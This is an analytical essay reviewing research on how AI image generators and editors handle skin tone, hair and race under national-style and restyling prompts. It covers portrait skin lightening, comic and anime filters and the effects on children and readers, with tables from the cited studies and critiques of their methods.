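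This shows that a word can influence the skin tone of people in a picture without describing anyone's skin, nationality or race, but not that a style word does so. Dialect is a clue to who is writing, and the model may have learned to draw people who resemble the writers of similar captions. The missing experiment could be done by repeating *DrawL* with a style word in place of the dialect and measuring hair as well as skin tone.

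*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared photographs, storyboards and four-panel comics, but did not vary the national style. The researchers gave six models the same 140 scenarios, half in English and half in Korean, and asked for each in all three formats. Each scenario involved two people and left open which of them had, for example, failed to help. The researchers recorded whether the picture followed a stereotype, went against it or stayed neutral. In the four commercial models, 25.9% of photographs followed the stereotype. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics.

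Comics leave less room for neutrality because a story has to show who did what, so the increase may not mean that they make the models more prejudiced. The table shows the English results for Google's Nano Banana 2, which had the largest increase. The second and fourth rows are derived from the published figures.

| | Photograph | Storyboard | Comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the stereotype | 17.4% | 34.8% | 44.9% |
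| Went against it | 10.1% | 23.2% | 36.2% |
| Neutral | 72.5% | 42.0% | 18.8% |
| Stereotyped share of the non-neutral pictures | 63% | 60% | 55% |

Pictures that went against the stereotype increased almost as much as those that followed it. Among pictures that did either, a slightly smaller share of comics than photographs followed the stereotype. Readers would still see more stereotypes in the comics, but this seems to be mainly because more of the comics did one or the other.

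Skin and hair could follow a different pattern, because even a photograph usually has to show them. Park and colleagues did not count either, but they noticed that some photographs used purple-dyed hair as a sign of mental illness. With Korean prompts, they saw Western-looking people and overly traditional East Asian imagery, and the two openly available models sometimes produced Japanese-style pictures. Those two models followed the prompts so poorly that 93.6% of their pictures counted as neutral.

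### Stories from other places

A story's language is a less explicit cue than a nationality or a style. In *A Progressive Evaluation Framework for Multicultural Analysis of Story Visualization*, Kapuriya, Hatami and Buitelaar (2025) used software to translate 1,000 English stories into Hindi and Chinese. Half the stories were based on photo albums and half on *The Flintstones*, an American cartoon. Three multilingual versions of Stable Diffusion illustrated each story in five separate scenes. People also rated a small sample that included pictures from GPT-4o and Gemini.

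In an example about a family gathering, the people's hairstyles, faces and clothes changed with the language, but this effect varied by model and story. For a Chinese story about a craft fair, the Stable Diffusion models kept Chinese facial features and clothing, but GPT-4o showed Chinese elements in only two of the five scenes and Gemini mainly in two. For a Hindi story about Fred and Wilma Flintstone, only the version based on SDXL added any Indian elements, and the characters still looked largely Western. Their Western look isn't necessarily a failure, since Wilma's red hair should stay the same in any language.

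These observations come from example pictures, and the study has no counts of skin tone or hair. Its closest measure is a score from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness, which three AI models gave after considering faces and clothes along with buildings and background objects. The SDXL version scored highest overall:

| Stories | English | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo albums | 4.12 | 3.89 | 3.95 |
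| *The Flintstones* | 3.87 | 3.40 | 3.18 |

Kapuriya and colleagues conclude that the models adapt least well to Hindi, but on this measure Chinese scored below Hindi for *The Flintstones* with all three Stable Diffusion versions. Poor translation may explain part of the drop from English. An automatic measure of translation quality gave the *Flintstones* stories 0.45 in Hindi and 0.39 in Chinese, compared with 0.82 and 0.74 for the photo albums. Human raters agreed little about cultural appropriateness, with a kappa between 0.16 and 0.26 depending on the language.

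One reported error was in the last scene of a Chinese story about families playing a game, where the people had narrowed eyes and nearly identical expressions. The prompt didn't ask for a Chinese style or, as far as the description shows, a particular kind of face, so the language alone may have led to a stereotype.

English prompts for foreign books can have the opposite result. Mahlow, Zanella and colleagues (2024), in *Illustrating Classic Brazilian Books using a Text-To-Image Diffusion Model*, used SDXL to illustrate seven books published between 1875 and 1915. They wrote five prompts per book and generated 300 pictures for each prompt. The prompt for Aurélia, the heroine of *Senhora*, asked for "concept art" of "a young woman, very beautiful" at a window, with suitors passing in carriages. All 300 pictures showed a white woman, so the model would probably draw anyone else less than about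 1% of the time for this prompt.

But Aurélia's prompt never mentioned Brazil or indicated that she came from a Brazilian novel. The 300 white women therefore show SDXL's default for a beautiful young woman in concept art, not how it renders Brazilian art. Other prompts named Rio de Janeiro, including one for the hero of *O Triste Fim de Policarpo Quaresma*, and Mahlow and colleagues report a tendency towards white people in those images too, but give no count. None of the published prompts specifies a Brazilian style. They name a medium or manner not tied to any country, such as "painting" or "realism".

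One of the published prompts describes Ernestina, a rich widow in Rio de Janeiro, as having "dark skin". A count of her 300 pictures would have shown how often concept art overrode that description. Another prompt was for a painting of a man from the "Brazilian backlands", and all 300 pictures show him in front of dense vegetation that the real backlands lack. The word "Brazilian" may have brought in the rainforest that foreigners associate with the country. A request for Brazilian style could similarly change how people look to match foreigners' associations with Brazil.

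### Two countries in one prompt

If a country's name influences everything in a picture, adding a second country should make the person look less like their stated nationality. *When Cultures Meet* (Bhalerao, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) provides 9,000 pictures that could help test this, some made with a prompting system called MosAIG. The pictures show people from Germany, India, Spain, the United States and Vietnam at 25 landmarks in those countries, with prompts such as "A Vietnamese girl wearing traditional attire, standing in front of the Golden Gate Bridge". The prompts state the person's nationality but never ask for a national style, so the landmark is only a rough substitute for a style word.

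Mixing countries did not consistently lower the automatic alignment scores. Indian and Vietnamese people at American landmarks scored 0.34, while Americans at the same landmarks scored 0.33. The lowest score was 0.28, for Vietnamese people at Spanish landmarks. These scores are reassuring about the scenes but are weak evidence about the people, because they came from CLIP, which can score a picture highly for the right dress and bridge even if the face or hair is wrong. Bhalerao and colleagues did not code skin or hair.

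MosAIG has several language models discuss and expand a simple prompt. In one example, it added "long, curly brown hair" to a prompt for a Vietnamese girl at Berlin's Brandenburg Gate. The image models then missed details of this kind, including curly hair. Perhaps a learned link between "Vietnamese" and straight hair outweighed the word "curly", much as braids may have outweighed "pale" in Lu's TrueSkin experiment. A few pictures can't establish that, but a simple test would be to request curly hair for each nationality and count how often it appears.

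### When the subject changes the style

An association between people and a style can also work in reverse. If most pictures of a subject share a style, naming the subject may be enough to produce that style. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tested this in *Synthetic History* (2025), using historical periods instead of countries. Their prompts combined 100 activities, such as cooking dinner, with ten periods in the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]". Three openly available models each made ten pictures per prompt, 30,000 in all.

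Software classified 93% of SDXL's pictures of the seventeenth century as engravings, though no prompt specified a style. It classified 86% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of that century and 88% of FLUX.1 Schnell's as paintings. The models had apparently learned the look of pictures made in a period and used it when depicting that period.

The researchers then asked SDXL for "a photorealistic image" and told it to avoid black and white. The table shows the most common style for each century before and after this change.

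| Century | Original prompt | "Photorealistic" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 93% engraving | 83% engraving |
| 18th | 89% engraving | 80% engraving |
| 19th | 61% engraving | 51% engraving |
| 20th | 35% illustration | 82% illustration |
| 21st | 83% illustration | 90% illustration |

The request reduced the tendency toward engravings only slightly, and it made illustrations more common for the two most recent centuries. The word "photorealistic" may be the reason, since people seldom use it for actual photographs and it may be more common in captions for drawings and computer graphics that resemble them. Asking for "a photograph" might have worked better. The style classifier was also only about 89% accurate on its validation images.

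Naming a country in a prompt may influence the picture's style in the same way. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić cite earlier research in which models often drew non-Western objects in a cartoonish manner. If the prompt "a Nigerian woman" is more likely than "a Swedish woman" to produce a painting, some of the measured difference in skin tone could come from the painting style. Nationality studies therefore need to check that their pictures are photographs, even when every prompt asks for one.

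The study's figures on race may have this problem. Compared with GPT-4o's estimates of who would plausibly have done each activity, the models generally showed too many white people, but the excess shrank by the twenty-first century. The classifier used to measure this was trained on photographs, and a similar one did badly on the faces in children's books. A second classifier agreed with it about race 90.8% of the time, but that one was also trained on photographs and could make the same mistakes with drawings. In two of the three models, the pictures changed from mostly paintings to mostly photographs over the same centuries. Part of the apparent change in race could therefore come from a difference in how well the software classifies painted and photographed faces. Comparing only pictures in the same medium would show how much of the change remains.

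## What happens to people when a picture is converted to a national style

Suppose a user gives an image editor a photograph of a woman with the prompt "Transform this image into the Nigerian style". If the editor darkens her skin, it makes a change the user didn't request. However, the researchers who tested this prompt counted it as a weakness when the editor left skin unchanged.

### Restyling a scene from another country

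*Exposing Blindspots* covers China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, and five families of openly available models: Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1, HiDream, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1. For the conversion test, the researchers generated photorealistic scenes with HiDream, then had editing models convert them using that one-sentence prompt, changing only the country named in it. The published examples start from Chinese and Nigerian scenes.

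The image-editing models kept the layout and the poses. They changed clothes, buildings and signs too little or made them worse, and Qwen-Image-Edit often just shifted the colours or added symbols of the target country. People often kept their original race and skin tone when the target was a country other than the United States, especially one in Africa or Asia. Those conversions also tended to look like drawings or paintings, while conversions to American style stayed photorealistic.

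This is the most direct evidence on style words and existing pictures, but it is thin. The researchers tested two AI image editors, judged the results by eye, and published no counts, so "often" could mean 55% of pictures or 95%. They also don't say what happened to people when the target was the United States. They single out the other countries, which suggests that people changed more in the American conversions. Those changes would be the hardest to defend, because an American can look like anyone in the source pictures.

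The researchers treat the drawings and paintings as a shortcut. But someone who asks for "Chinese style" may well want a painting, and the photographs are arguably odder. "American style" doesn't suggest a particular way of painting, and the image editors seem to have treated an ordinary photograph as already American.

The study's text-to-image results fit this. The researchers grouped each model's pictures into clusters of similar images and compared how the pictures for each country were spread across them. Pictures from prompts that named no country were most like the American ones, with a similarity of 0.892 out of 1. The Chinese and Korean pictures were almost as similar to each other, at 0.888. The pictures included food, houses and wildlife, so the 0.892 result describes a default for whole scenes and is weak evidence about faces.

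The difference in medium also makes skin harder to compare. A new palette can change the skin tone reading for the same person, and it can mislead viewers too. *NPRportrait 1.0* (2020), a benchmark for software that turns portrait photographs into art, recorded viewers' errors about the sitters' ethnicity. With one mosaic-like technique, viewers made more errors as the photographs became more complex, perhaps because the mosaic's uniformly coloured boundaries diluted the skin tone.

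### Whether the person should change

*Exposing Blindspots* sets two contradictory standards for a good conversion. The test was meant to preserve "the subject's identity and pose", but the researchers describe unchanged race and skin tone as "weak identity adaptation".

The prompt asked only for a style, and a picture in a Nigerian style can show a Chinese farmer, so the face did not need to change. On a charitable reading, "identity" might mean the person's role, so that a bride stays a bride while everything else in the scene, including her face, should become Nigerian. An unchanged face would then be one more sign that the editor adds a flag and leaves the rest alone.

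Several of the same researchers later took the opposite position in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026), arguing that portrait editors should preserve features such as race and skin tone "unless the user explicitly requests otherwise". This is the better rule, but naming a style should not count as such a request.

Some users do want the conversion to change the people in a picture. *An image speaks a thousand words, but can everyone listen?* is about adapting pictures so that an audience in another country can relate to them, as publishers do with school worksheets and companies with advertisements. A Nigerian publisher, for example, might reasonably want the children in a Swedish worksheet to look like its own readers.

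Even then, changing the people is optional. For the American version of the Japanese cartoon *Doraemon*, the adapters replaced omelette rice with pancakes, chopsticks with forks and yen with dollars, but kept most of the Japanese setting. None of the changes the study lists affects a character's skin or hair. The researchers also point out that some pictures are meant to show an audience another culture, and adapting those would defeat the purpose.

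The right result therefore depends on both the picture and the instruction.

| Original picture | Instruction | Skin and hair |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the user's family | "Make this a Japanese woodblock print" | Keep, as far as the medium allows |
| Stock photo of a Chinese farmer | "Transform this into the Nigerian style" | Keep |
| Stock photo of a Chinese farmer | "Change this to show a farmer in Nigeria" | May change |
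| Advertisement with unknown models | "Adapt this for customers in Nigeria" | May change, if the user wants local models |
| Portrait of the user | "Make my hair blond" | Change the hair only |

The medium matters in the first row because some materials and conventions determine the colour. The editor can still keep the hair's shape and length.

When the instruction is unclear, keeping the same person is safer. A user who wanted a Nigerian farmer will see at once that the man is still Chinese and can ask for the change, whereas someone who wanted the same man would have to notice that his skin had become slightly lighter and then describe how it looked before.

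An editor may leave a face unchanged because it is incapable of changing it, so an unchanged face doesn't prove that the editor can tell a style from a person. The adaptation study tested one editor, InstructPix2Pix, by instructing it to make pictures "culturally relevant" to one of seven countries. The editor often changed nothing that raters could see. In other cases it added flag colours, or put cherry blossom and Mount Fuji in pictures for Japan whether or not they belonged there.

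Methods that used a language model to plan the change did better, but even the best method for each country succeeded with only 5% of pictures for Nigeria and 30% for Japan. A picture counted as a success if it had visibly changed, still showed the same category of thing and seemed more relevant to the country than the original. The pictures in this part of the study each showed a single concept, such as a food or a celebration, and the raters did not assess skin or hair. The image editor is also several generations old.

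### Five edits in a row

*Exposing Blindspots* also tested repeated edits. Each editor received the instruction "Change the image to represent {era} {subcategory} in {Country}" five times in a row, with a subcategory such as "bride and groom". The instruction specifies a scene in a country, so it is closer to a nationality prompt than to a style request, and changing the couple's appearance could be a legitimate response.

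Seventeen experts rated pictures of their own countries, two for India and three for each of the other five countries. They scored image quality and cultural representation from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the two scores. The table shows how this average and CLIP's alignment score changed between the original and the fifth edit. Both columns are averages of the published figures for the six countries.

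| Editor | Human rating | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | −3% | −0.7% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | −48% | +1.4% |
| HiDream-E1.1 | −50% | +1.9% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | −49% | +3.3% |
| NextStep-1 | −54% | −2.9% |

For four of the five editors, human ratings fell by about half while the CLIP score barely changed, so a developer who relied on CLIP would have missed the problem.

The researchers interpret the fall in ratings as a loss of cultural accuracy, but the rating combines culture with image quality, so the two effects can't be separated. An automatic score for visual appeal also fell, and it followed the human ratings closely (a correlation of 0.78). Repeated editing may have caused part of the decline by degrading the images. That would also explain Stable Diffusion's good result, since it altered the pictures least.

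The experts did not rate skin or hair separately. Repeated editing may still change both, because the editor redraws the face every time, even when the user only wants to correct a sleeve.

Another of the study's tests would be a good way to examine skin and hair. The researchers gave the editors a picture of a green mannequin on a white background and told them to add a capital city, a sign, food, "modern {CountryAdj} clothing" and traditional accessories. The mannequin has no human skin colour, so if it turned brown in Nigerian clothing and pale in American clothing, the country's name would be the likely cause. The experts rated image quality, cultural accuracy and how well each edit followed the prompt, but the study doesn't report whether the editors gave the mannequin skin or hair.

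### Lighter skin in edited portraits

Seo and colleagues provide the best measurements of skin in edited pictures, although none of their prompts names a country or a style. They chose 84 portrait photographs from FairFace, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. Three AI editors then applied 20 prompts to each portrait, producing 5,040 pictures. Half of the prompts described occupations, such as senior executive or cleaner, and the other half described situations, such as illness or old age.

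Two AI models scored how much each person had changed. They judged that skin had become lighter in 62% to 71% of the pictures, depending on the editor. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. Clear or possible changes of race were much rarer, at 14% for Indian people and 1% for White people.

These results may explain why *Exposing Blindspots* found that people kept their race and skin tone. A person's skin can become a little lighter without their race appearing to change, and someone checking by eye would easily miss it. Both studies tested versions of Qwen's editor, which also lightened skin in the portrait study.

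The percentages make the amount of lightening look more certain than it is. On a scale where 3 means no change, the AI models gave the three editors average scores of 3.46 to 3.64 for a sample of 500 pictures. Human raters gave the same pictures 3.18 to 3.22, or about a third as much lightening. Both the human raters and the AI models found that the lightening differed between racial groups.

Some of the lightening probably has nothing to do with race. White people also came out lighter 44% of the time, so the editors may have been adding the bright, even lighting of a professional portrait. That doesn't explain why the figure was about 30 points higher for Indian and Black people, although part of the gap may exist because very light skin has less room to become lighter. Each racial group also included only 12 people, so a few unusual photographs could affect its result.

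Repeating the experiment with style words would distinguish two possible errors. Suppose an AI editor converts the same portrait of a Black woman to Swedish, Japanese and Nigerian watercolour, and to watercolour with no country named. If her skin lightens by the same amount in all four versions, the editor is shifting it towards a default tone. If her skin lightens in the Swedish version and darkens in the Nigerian one, the editor is changing it in response to the country's name.

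### How a converter loses skin colour

Developers of comic filters ran into this problem early. Naver Webtoon, a Korean publisher of online comics, offers a service that redraws users' photographs in the style of its comics. *A Framework for Portrait Stylization with Skin-Tone Awareness and Nudity Identification* (Kim, Kim and Nam, 2024) describes how an ordinary version of such a converter gave users' portraits the skin tone of the comic's characters. The converter imitated the style of a particular comic, which is narrower than a national style.

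The developers had used 15 or fewer portraits to adapt Stable Diffusion 1.5 to each comic, and they traced the error to the narrow range of skin tones in those pictures. The same confusion of style and people occurs with country names in captions, but each training set here is small enough to look through in a minute.

The conversion process can make this worse. A diffusion-based converter adds noise to the photograph and then redraws it, and a setting called denoising strength determines how much of the original is lost. The ordinary version used a strength of 0.9 out of 1, which leaves little of the original colour. It also received a depth map, which records how far each part of the scene is from the camera. The map preserves the shape of a face but contains no colour, so the model had to get the skin tone from somewhere else.

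The improved version used 40 to 50 training pictures per comic, with skin tones from very dark to very light, and redrew each photograph in two gentler stages, at strengths of 0.4 and 0.5. Twenty-four people from the webtoon industry ranked three methods by how well the results matched the user's skin tone, with 5 points for first place, 3 for second and 1 for third. The improved version averaged 4.31 points and the ordinary one 1.53.

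This scoring ranks the methods but doesn't measure how accurate each one was. The developers changed the training pictures and the denoising strength at the same time, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more. But it shows that a converter can keep a comic's style without giving everyone its characters' skin tone.

*WebtoonMe* (2022), a paper on converting pictures to the style of Korean comics, reported that faces tended to be "whitewashed" when the target character had light skin. In November 2022, the Chinese company Tencent launched Different Dimension Me, which converts photographs to anime. According to TechBriefly (2022) and Pandaily's *Tencent’s Anime AI Picture Generator Hits Global Social Platforms*, critics complained that it changed Black people's skin tone, turned afros into hats and turned Black people into animals.

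Neither outlet gives counts. When the converter replaced afros with hats, it apparently kept the outline of the hair but misclassified it, perhaps because few of the anime characters in its training data had afros.

### Older apps and portrait filters

Researchers noticed uneven treatment of dark and light faces before text prompts became common. In *Biases in Generative Art*, Srinivasan and Uchino tested GoART, an app that converts pictures to the style of an art movement. They used it on *Black Matriarch*, a painting by the American folk artist Clementine Hunter, and on a white Renaissance sculpture by Desiderio da Settignano. The Expressionist style tinted the woman's face strongly red and the sculpture's face much less. The Byzantine style turned her face blue, while fairer faces again changed less.

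The objection is that the app treated the two faces differently, not that it made one red, since Expressionist painters often used unnatural colours. However, one face was a painting and the other a sculpture. There could also be a simpler cause than a learned association with race, because an app that recolours dark areas more strongly than light ones would produce the same difference with any subject. That would still be unfair to dark-skinned users. Photographs of several people in the same light would have made a better test.

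Srinivasan and Uchino also criticise developers who took yellowish pictures as evidence that a model had learned ukiyo-e, the Japanese tradition best known for woodblock prints. Ukiyo-e also involves flat colour, asymmetry and unusual cropping. A converter that has learned only the yellow will apply it to the whole picture, including skin.

Another app in the study, AIportraits, turned photographs into Renaissance-style portraits and lightened the skin of the Black actress Tessa Thompson. Its developers had trained it on about 45,000 portraits, mostly of white people. The app learned the style and who usually appears in it from the same pictures, much as image generators do with a national style.

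Later filters made similar changes without such an obvious source. The OECD's *AI Image Generator Alters Asian Student's Race in Headshot, Exposing Racial Bias* (2023) describes how Rona Wang, an Asian student at MIT, wanted a professional headshot from Playground AI. The picture gave her lighter skin and blue eyes, although the word "professional" doesn't refer to a country or race.

TikTok's AI studio photo filter gave users portraits that often looked like photographs from the 1940s. In *TikTok’s AI studio photo filter is lightening skin*, Crimmins described an Asian woman who tried it eight times and looked white in every portrait, and a Black woman whose skin it made much lighter. A few examples can't show how often the filter lightened skin, because people had used it in videos almost 4 million times and those with striking failures had more reason to post about them.

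TikTok's oil painting filter is closer to a request for a style. In *Unsurprisingly, TikTok’s AI Oil Painting filter is white-washing users*, Crimmins reported that it lightened the skin of an Afro-Latina user and gave blue eyes to an Asian user and a Tunisian one. It depicted one Black user faithfully but added a white woman who resembled the user. Crimmins blames biased training data, which is plausible, especially if the paintings in that data mostly showed Europeans. But the evidence is much weaker than for AIportraits, because the article doesn't identify the filter's training images.

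### The Ghibli portraits of 2025

The largest wave of conversions to a Japanese-looking style began in March 2025, when OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o. Axios' *New ChatGPT update spurs flood of Ghibli-style portraits* reported that people were converting old photographs, including family pictures, to the style of the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli. Although this is one studio's style, it is the closest many users have come to asking for a national one.

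No published study appears to have measured skin tone or hair in these conversions. The evidence is anecdotal, and some of it concerns other features. The newsletter Decode with Adrija quotes Prerna Subramanian, an assistant professor at OP Jindal Global University in India, who converted a photograph of herself and her mother. She wrote that the tool had made her mother, "a brown, full-bodied, older woman", "grotesquely bloated", and that she herself looked like "an exotic tomato".

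The second description might refer to red skin, a round face or both. If it meant the skin, the cause could be Ghibli's palette, a change to the person or a one-off bad result. Converting the same photograph several times, to Ghibli style and to a plain cartoon, would help distinguish these explanations. Testing whether the tool treated other people differently would also require photographs of many of them, including some with light skin.

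## Effects on readers who do not match the depicted type

A picture book in which every Swede is blond leaves out several kinds of Swedish reader. Some belong to minorities that have lived in the country for centuries, such as the Roma. Others moved there, have parents who did, or have one parent from Sweden and one from elsewhere. The book also leaves out brown-haired members of the majority, who differ from the type only in hair color and may outnumber all the other groups combined. Other national styles can leave out similar readers, such as a Japanese boy with a Brazilian father or a Nigerian girl with albinism.

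A picture of a blond Swedish heroine affects some readers who do not look like her more than others. People rarely doubt that a brown-haired Swede is Swedish, so the picture does her little harm. Strangers may already ask a Black Swede where she is from, and seeing many books about blond Swedes could make her think the question is fair.

### A Swedish story for a Black Swedish child

Suppose a father in Malmö asks for an illustrated bedtime story "in Swedish style" about a girl who loses her first tooth. His daughter is Black and was born in the city. The generator draws the girl, her parents, her dentist and her best friend all as blond. No page is insulting, and each could appear in a real Swedish picture book. The harm is that his daughter sees her own country with nobody in it who looks like her, though he asked only for a style.

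When the user tries again and adds that the heroine is Black, she appears, but the story may treat her colour as something to explain. It might make her a foreigner in her own town by casting her as the new girl in class or having the blond children teach her about Midsummer.

This example is invented, but Park and colleagues saw image models add similar explanations when they drew storyboards and comics. The models showed a truck driver who failed to help someone as confused or incompetent, but an optometrist who did the same as busy. They also repeatedly gave a North Korean defector worn-out clothes or military-looking details. The prompts described the people and did not ask for a national style, and the researchers did not count how often each pattern occurred. Still, the examples show that balancing the faces in a picture story can leave part of the problem in place, because the plot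 also affects who readers think belongs.

A story illustrated with blond Swedes can also mislead a child in Brazil who has never met a Swede. Each picture is true of some Swedes, but together the pictures exaggerate how many are blond. This can affect a girl in Malmö who isn't blond even if she never reads the book, since she may one day meet people who have.

The father of a Swedish girl who isn't blond needs several attempts to get a picture that looks like her, while a blond girl's father gets one on the first try. Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, call this a quality-of-service harm, because the same product works worse for some users and takes them more work. They class absence and demeaning pictures as representational harms. Developers need different fixes for absence and for ignored descriptions. A more varied default would reduce absence, but it wouldn't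 help a father whose explicit description the model ignores. A model that followed every description would still draw only blond Swedes for users who didn't describe the people.

### The work of getting a character right

The extra work is the best documented of these harms, though only in small groups. *What If AI Carried Her Imagination?* (Li, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a storytelling programme for ten Black girls aged 10 to 12 in Pittsburgh, held over seven weekends between January and March 2025. The programme drew on Afrofuturism, a movement that imagines the future and its technology from a Black perspective. The girls used ChatGPT to write stories and draw the characters. Nearly all who created human characters found that ChatGPT often drew white or light-skinned people by default.

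One girl asked for "darker skin" more than six times without success. She then tried wordings including "make her look like an African American" and "Blacker" until she was satisfied with the skin and could move on to the hair. Another girl asked for a girl in pyjamas with curly hair and brown eyes, but when she requested shorter hair and darker skin, the generator produced an image of a boy.

A third girl wanted a 14-year-old rock star who rebels "to make the world normal again". Her attempts show several different ways to fail.

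| What she added | What she got |
|---|---|
| "Light skin", with wavy brown hair and rock-star clothes | A white girl |
| "A light chocolate skin" | A girl closer to the one she had in mind |
| "Full body please" | A white girl again |
| "An African girl" | A picture she accepted |

The first failure came from vocabulary. Li and colleagues explain that in Black communities "light skin" commonly refers to lighter-complexioned Black people, but the system treated the term as meaning white. The second failure is stranger, because she had already corrected the skin and was asking only for a longer view. ChatGPT probably made a new picture from a new prompt that omitted the description of her skin. OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o only at the end of March 2025, so the girls were probably using the older DALL-E 3. A current model that edits the existing picture may avoid this mistake.

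In a story by a girl from Pittsburgh, the heroine stayed dark-skinned only after the prompt described her as "African". Some of the girls chose that word themselves, as in "an African rich girl wearing Jordan shoes", and it is fine when it is what the user means. But if a place name works better than a colour, users who want a dark-skinned American or Swede have to describe her as someone from elsewhere.

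The published pictures are recreations that the researchers made from the girls' prompts to protect the children's privacy. The programme had no comparison group, and a blond character can also take several tries to generate. Lan and colleagues' East Asian participants never got a satisfactory picture on the first attempt. To measure the extra work, researchers would have to ask children of different appearance to generate pictures of themselves and count the prompts each child needed.

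*Grillz on a hijabi* (Solyst, Fong and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-day fashion workshop with five Black Muslim girls aged 14 to 18 in the American Pacific Northwest. The girls designed clothing collections, mainly with ChatGPT-4o, and the researchers analysed 131 of their pictures. Most of the women in the pictures had light skin and thin bodies. One girl said that "even when asking for a hijab, it keeps showing people with white skin".

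The same girl started with the prompt "gothic dress" and expanded it, a word or two at a time, to "long red gothic spooky web dress". She then added "modest", because the dress showed too much skin, and "poc", for "person of colour", because every model pictured so far had been light-skinned. Finally, she replaced "poc" with "hijab".

One picture showed a fringe sticking out from under a hijab, which is meant to cover the hair. When another participant asked for "no makeup", the model replaced the whole face with a more masculine one. She had also noticed that "Khaleeji", an Arabic word for someone from the Gulf, always produced a man.

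The girls in Solyst and colleagues' workshop named styles of dress rather than national styles, but this is still closer to the question than the Pittsburgh programme. The girl with the gothic dress suggested that the system was used to "the majority of people that wear that style, like goth", and so overlooked everyone else who wears it. Her explanation fits the way captions link styles to people. Another girl tried "Juminocore", a retro look with a Japanese name, and got pictures that looked Japanese but did not show the fashion she meant. The researchers thought the word's origin might be responsible. If so, the name of a style can make a picture look as if it comes from a particular country even when the user is only asking for clothes. Comparing "a woman in a gothic dress" with "a woman in a red dress" over a few hundred pictures would show whether the word "gothic" makes the women paler.

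Some groups cannot get images that resemble them, however they reword their prompts. A Rohingya participant from Myanmar told Kiden and colleagues that he had tried "almost every AI platform" and that the faces were always very different from those of his people. He did the extra work and still had no images that represented them.

The way a company runs a model may make retrying less useful. Kiden and colleagues noticed that Gemini's pictures from similar prompts were unusually alike when generated within a short time of each other, even for different users. They suspected that Google was reusing partial results to save computing time, but could not confirm it. If they were right, a user who gets a bad first picture is more likely to get a bad second one, and some of the sameness that researchers attribute to the model would come from this reuse.

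### Evidence that pictures change beliefs

The best evidence on readers who do not match the depicted type comes from four survey experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues, who published their plan in advance. The participants were US residents whose first language was English. Each saw six generated faces, answered questions about each one, and then estimated a percentage for a whole group.

| Final question | Less varied pictures | More varied pictures |
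|---|---|---|
| What share of US chefs, dietitians or journalists are White? | All six White | One from each of six racial groups |
| What share of US accountants, mathematicians or tailors are men? | All six men | Three men, three women |
| What share of Middle Eastern men have beards? | All six bearded | Varying facial hair |
| What share of Middle Eastern women cover their heads? | All six covered | Three covered, three not |

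For comparison, 135 other people answered each question without seeing any pictures. The more varied pictures lowered the estimates for all four questions. The less varied ones raised them for every question except the share of White people in an occupation, where the effect was not significant.

The questions about beards and head coverings are the most relevant here. The less varied faces came from SDXL, which makes Middle Eastern people look more alike than any other group the researchers tested. So people who saw SDXL's usual Middle Eastern man came away with a narrower idea of Middle Eastern men. But the researchers named a race or region in their prompts and asked for photographs, so they did not directly test drawings in a national style, and none of their final questions was about skin tone.

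The results probably exaggerate the effect of pictures in ordinary reading. Before estimating how many men have beards, participants had to describe the facial hair in all six pictures, which few readers do. They gave their estimates straight afterwards, so the effect may not last. The researchers measured bias against the answers of people who had seen no pictures, not against the true percentages, so a lower estimate isn't always more accurate. In a country where nearly every woman covers her head, for example, showing three women out of six without a covering would make people's beliefs less accurate.

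Researchers told half the participants in each experiment that the pictures were AI-generated and the other half that an artist had made them. This made no significant difference. Labels inside a book may have even less effect. In North Carolina State University's *How Parents and Kids Really Feel About AI-Generated Images in Children's Books*, researchers observed 13 families reading illustrated stories with children aged 4 to 8. Some of the pictures had small labels indicating whether AI had made them, and most parents and children neither noticed nor used them. Telling readers that a picture is AI-generated therefore seems unlikely to stop it from influencing them.

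AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that narrow depictions of a group can also damage its members' self-esteem and sense of belonging. They base this on psychological theories about how people compare themselves with others, but did not test it. Their participants estimated facts about other people rather than judging whether they themselves belonged to a country.

Adukia and colleagues' often-cited work on American children's books measures what award-winning books from the last hundred years contain and who buys them, not how they affect children. Characters with darker skin became more common over time, but the most influential books kept showing lighter skin than the others, even among characters of the same race. A Black girl who found a Black character in one of the most influential books would therefore tend to find a lighter-skinned one. The books also showed children with lighter skin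 than adults, although real skin tone doesn't differ systematically between the two.

The sales figures are better evidence that representation matters to readers, because people tended to buy books about people like themselves. Books centred on less dominant groups cost more, and libraries serving mostly White communities held fewer copies of them. Families evidently care who is in the pictures, though choosing a book doesn't prove that they benefit from it.

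Image generators may also have an advantage over printed books. A parent who can't find or afford a book about a Black Swedish girl can ask a generator for one, and the girls in Pittsburgh did get Black heroines in stories they had invented. Readers whom the default serves worst benefit most, provided they keep trying.

### Disagreement about what is demeaning

People from the same country don't all object to the same pictures. Kiden and colleagues had Gemini make 312 pictures, three for each of 13 prompts about each of eight countries. Members of the research team and 16 other people then judged the pictures of their own countries. The prompts read "Generate an image of a person in" a country, or asked for a breakfast or birthday party there, and none specified an artistic style.

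The raters saw stereotypes in nearly three quarters of the pictures and found about half of those demeaning. The Swiss raters saw a stereotype in every picture of Switzerland but called none demeaning. They said the pictures showed an idealised Switzerland that the country itself promotes, partly to attract tourists. The Ugandan raters called 60% of theirs demeaning. Gemini had drawn only rural places and poorer people, even when the prompt named the capital, Kampala. One rater feared that such pictures would keep tourists away.

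The two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same industry. A stereotype seems to hurt less when it is flattering and when the people it depicts can show the world what they look like in other ways. This suggests that "everyone is blond" is a milder insult to Sweden than "everyone lives in a hut" is to Uganda. That is fair for Sweden as a whole, but a flattering national image can please most of the country and still leave out a girl in Malmö who doesn't match it. If the country promotes that image itself, she has more reason to feel that the omission is official.

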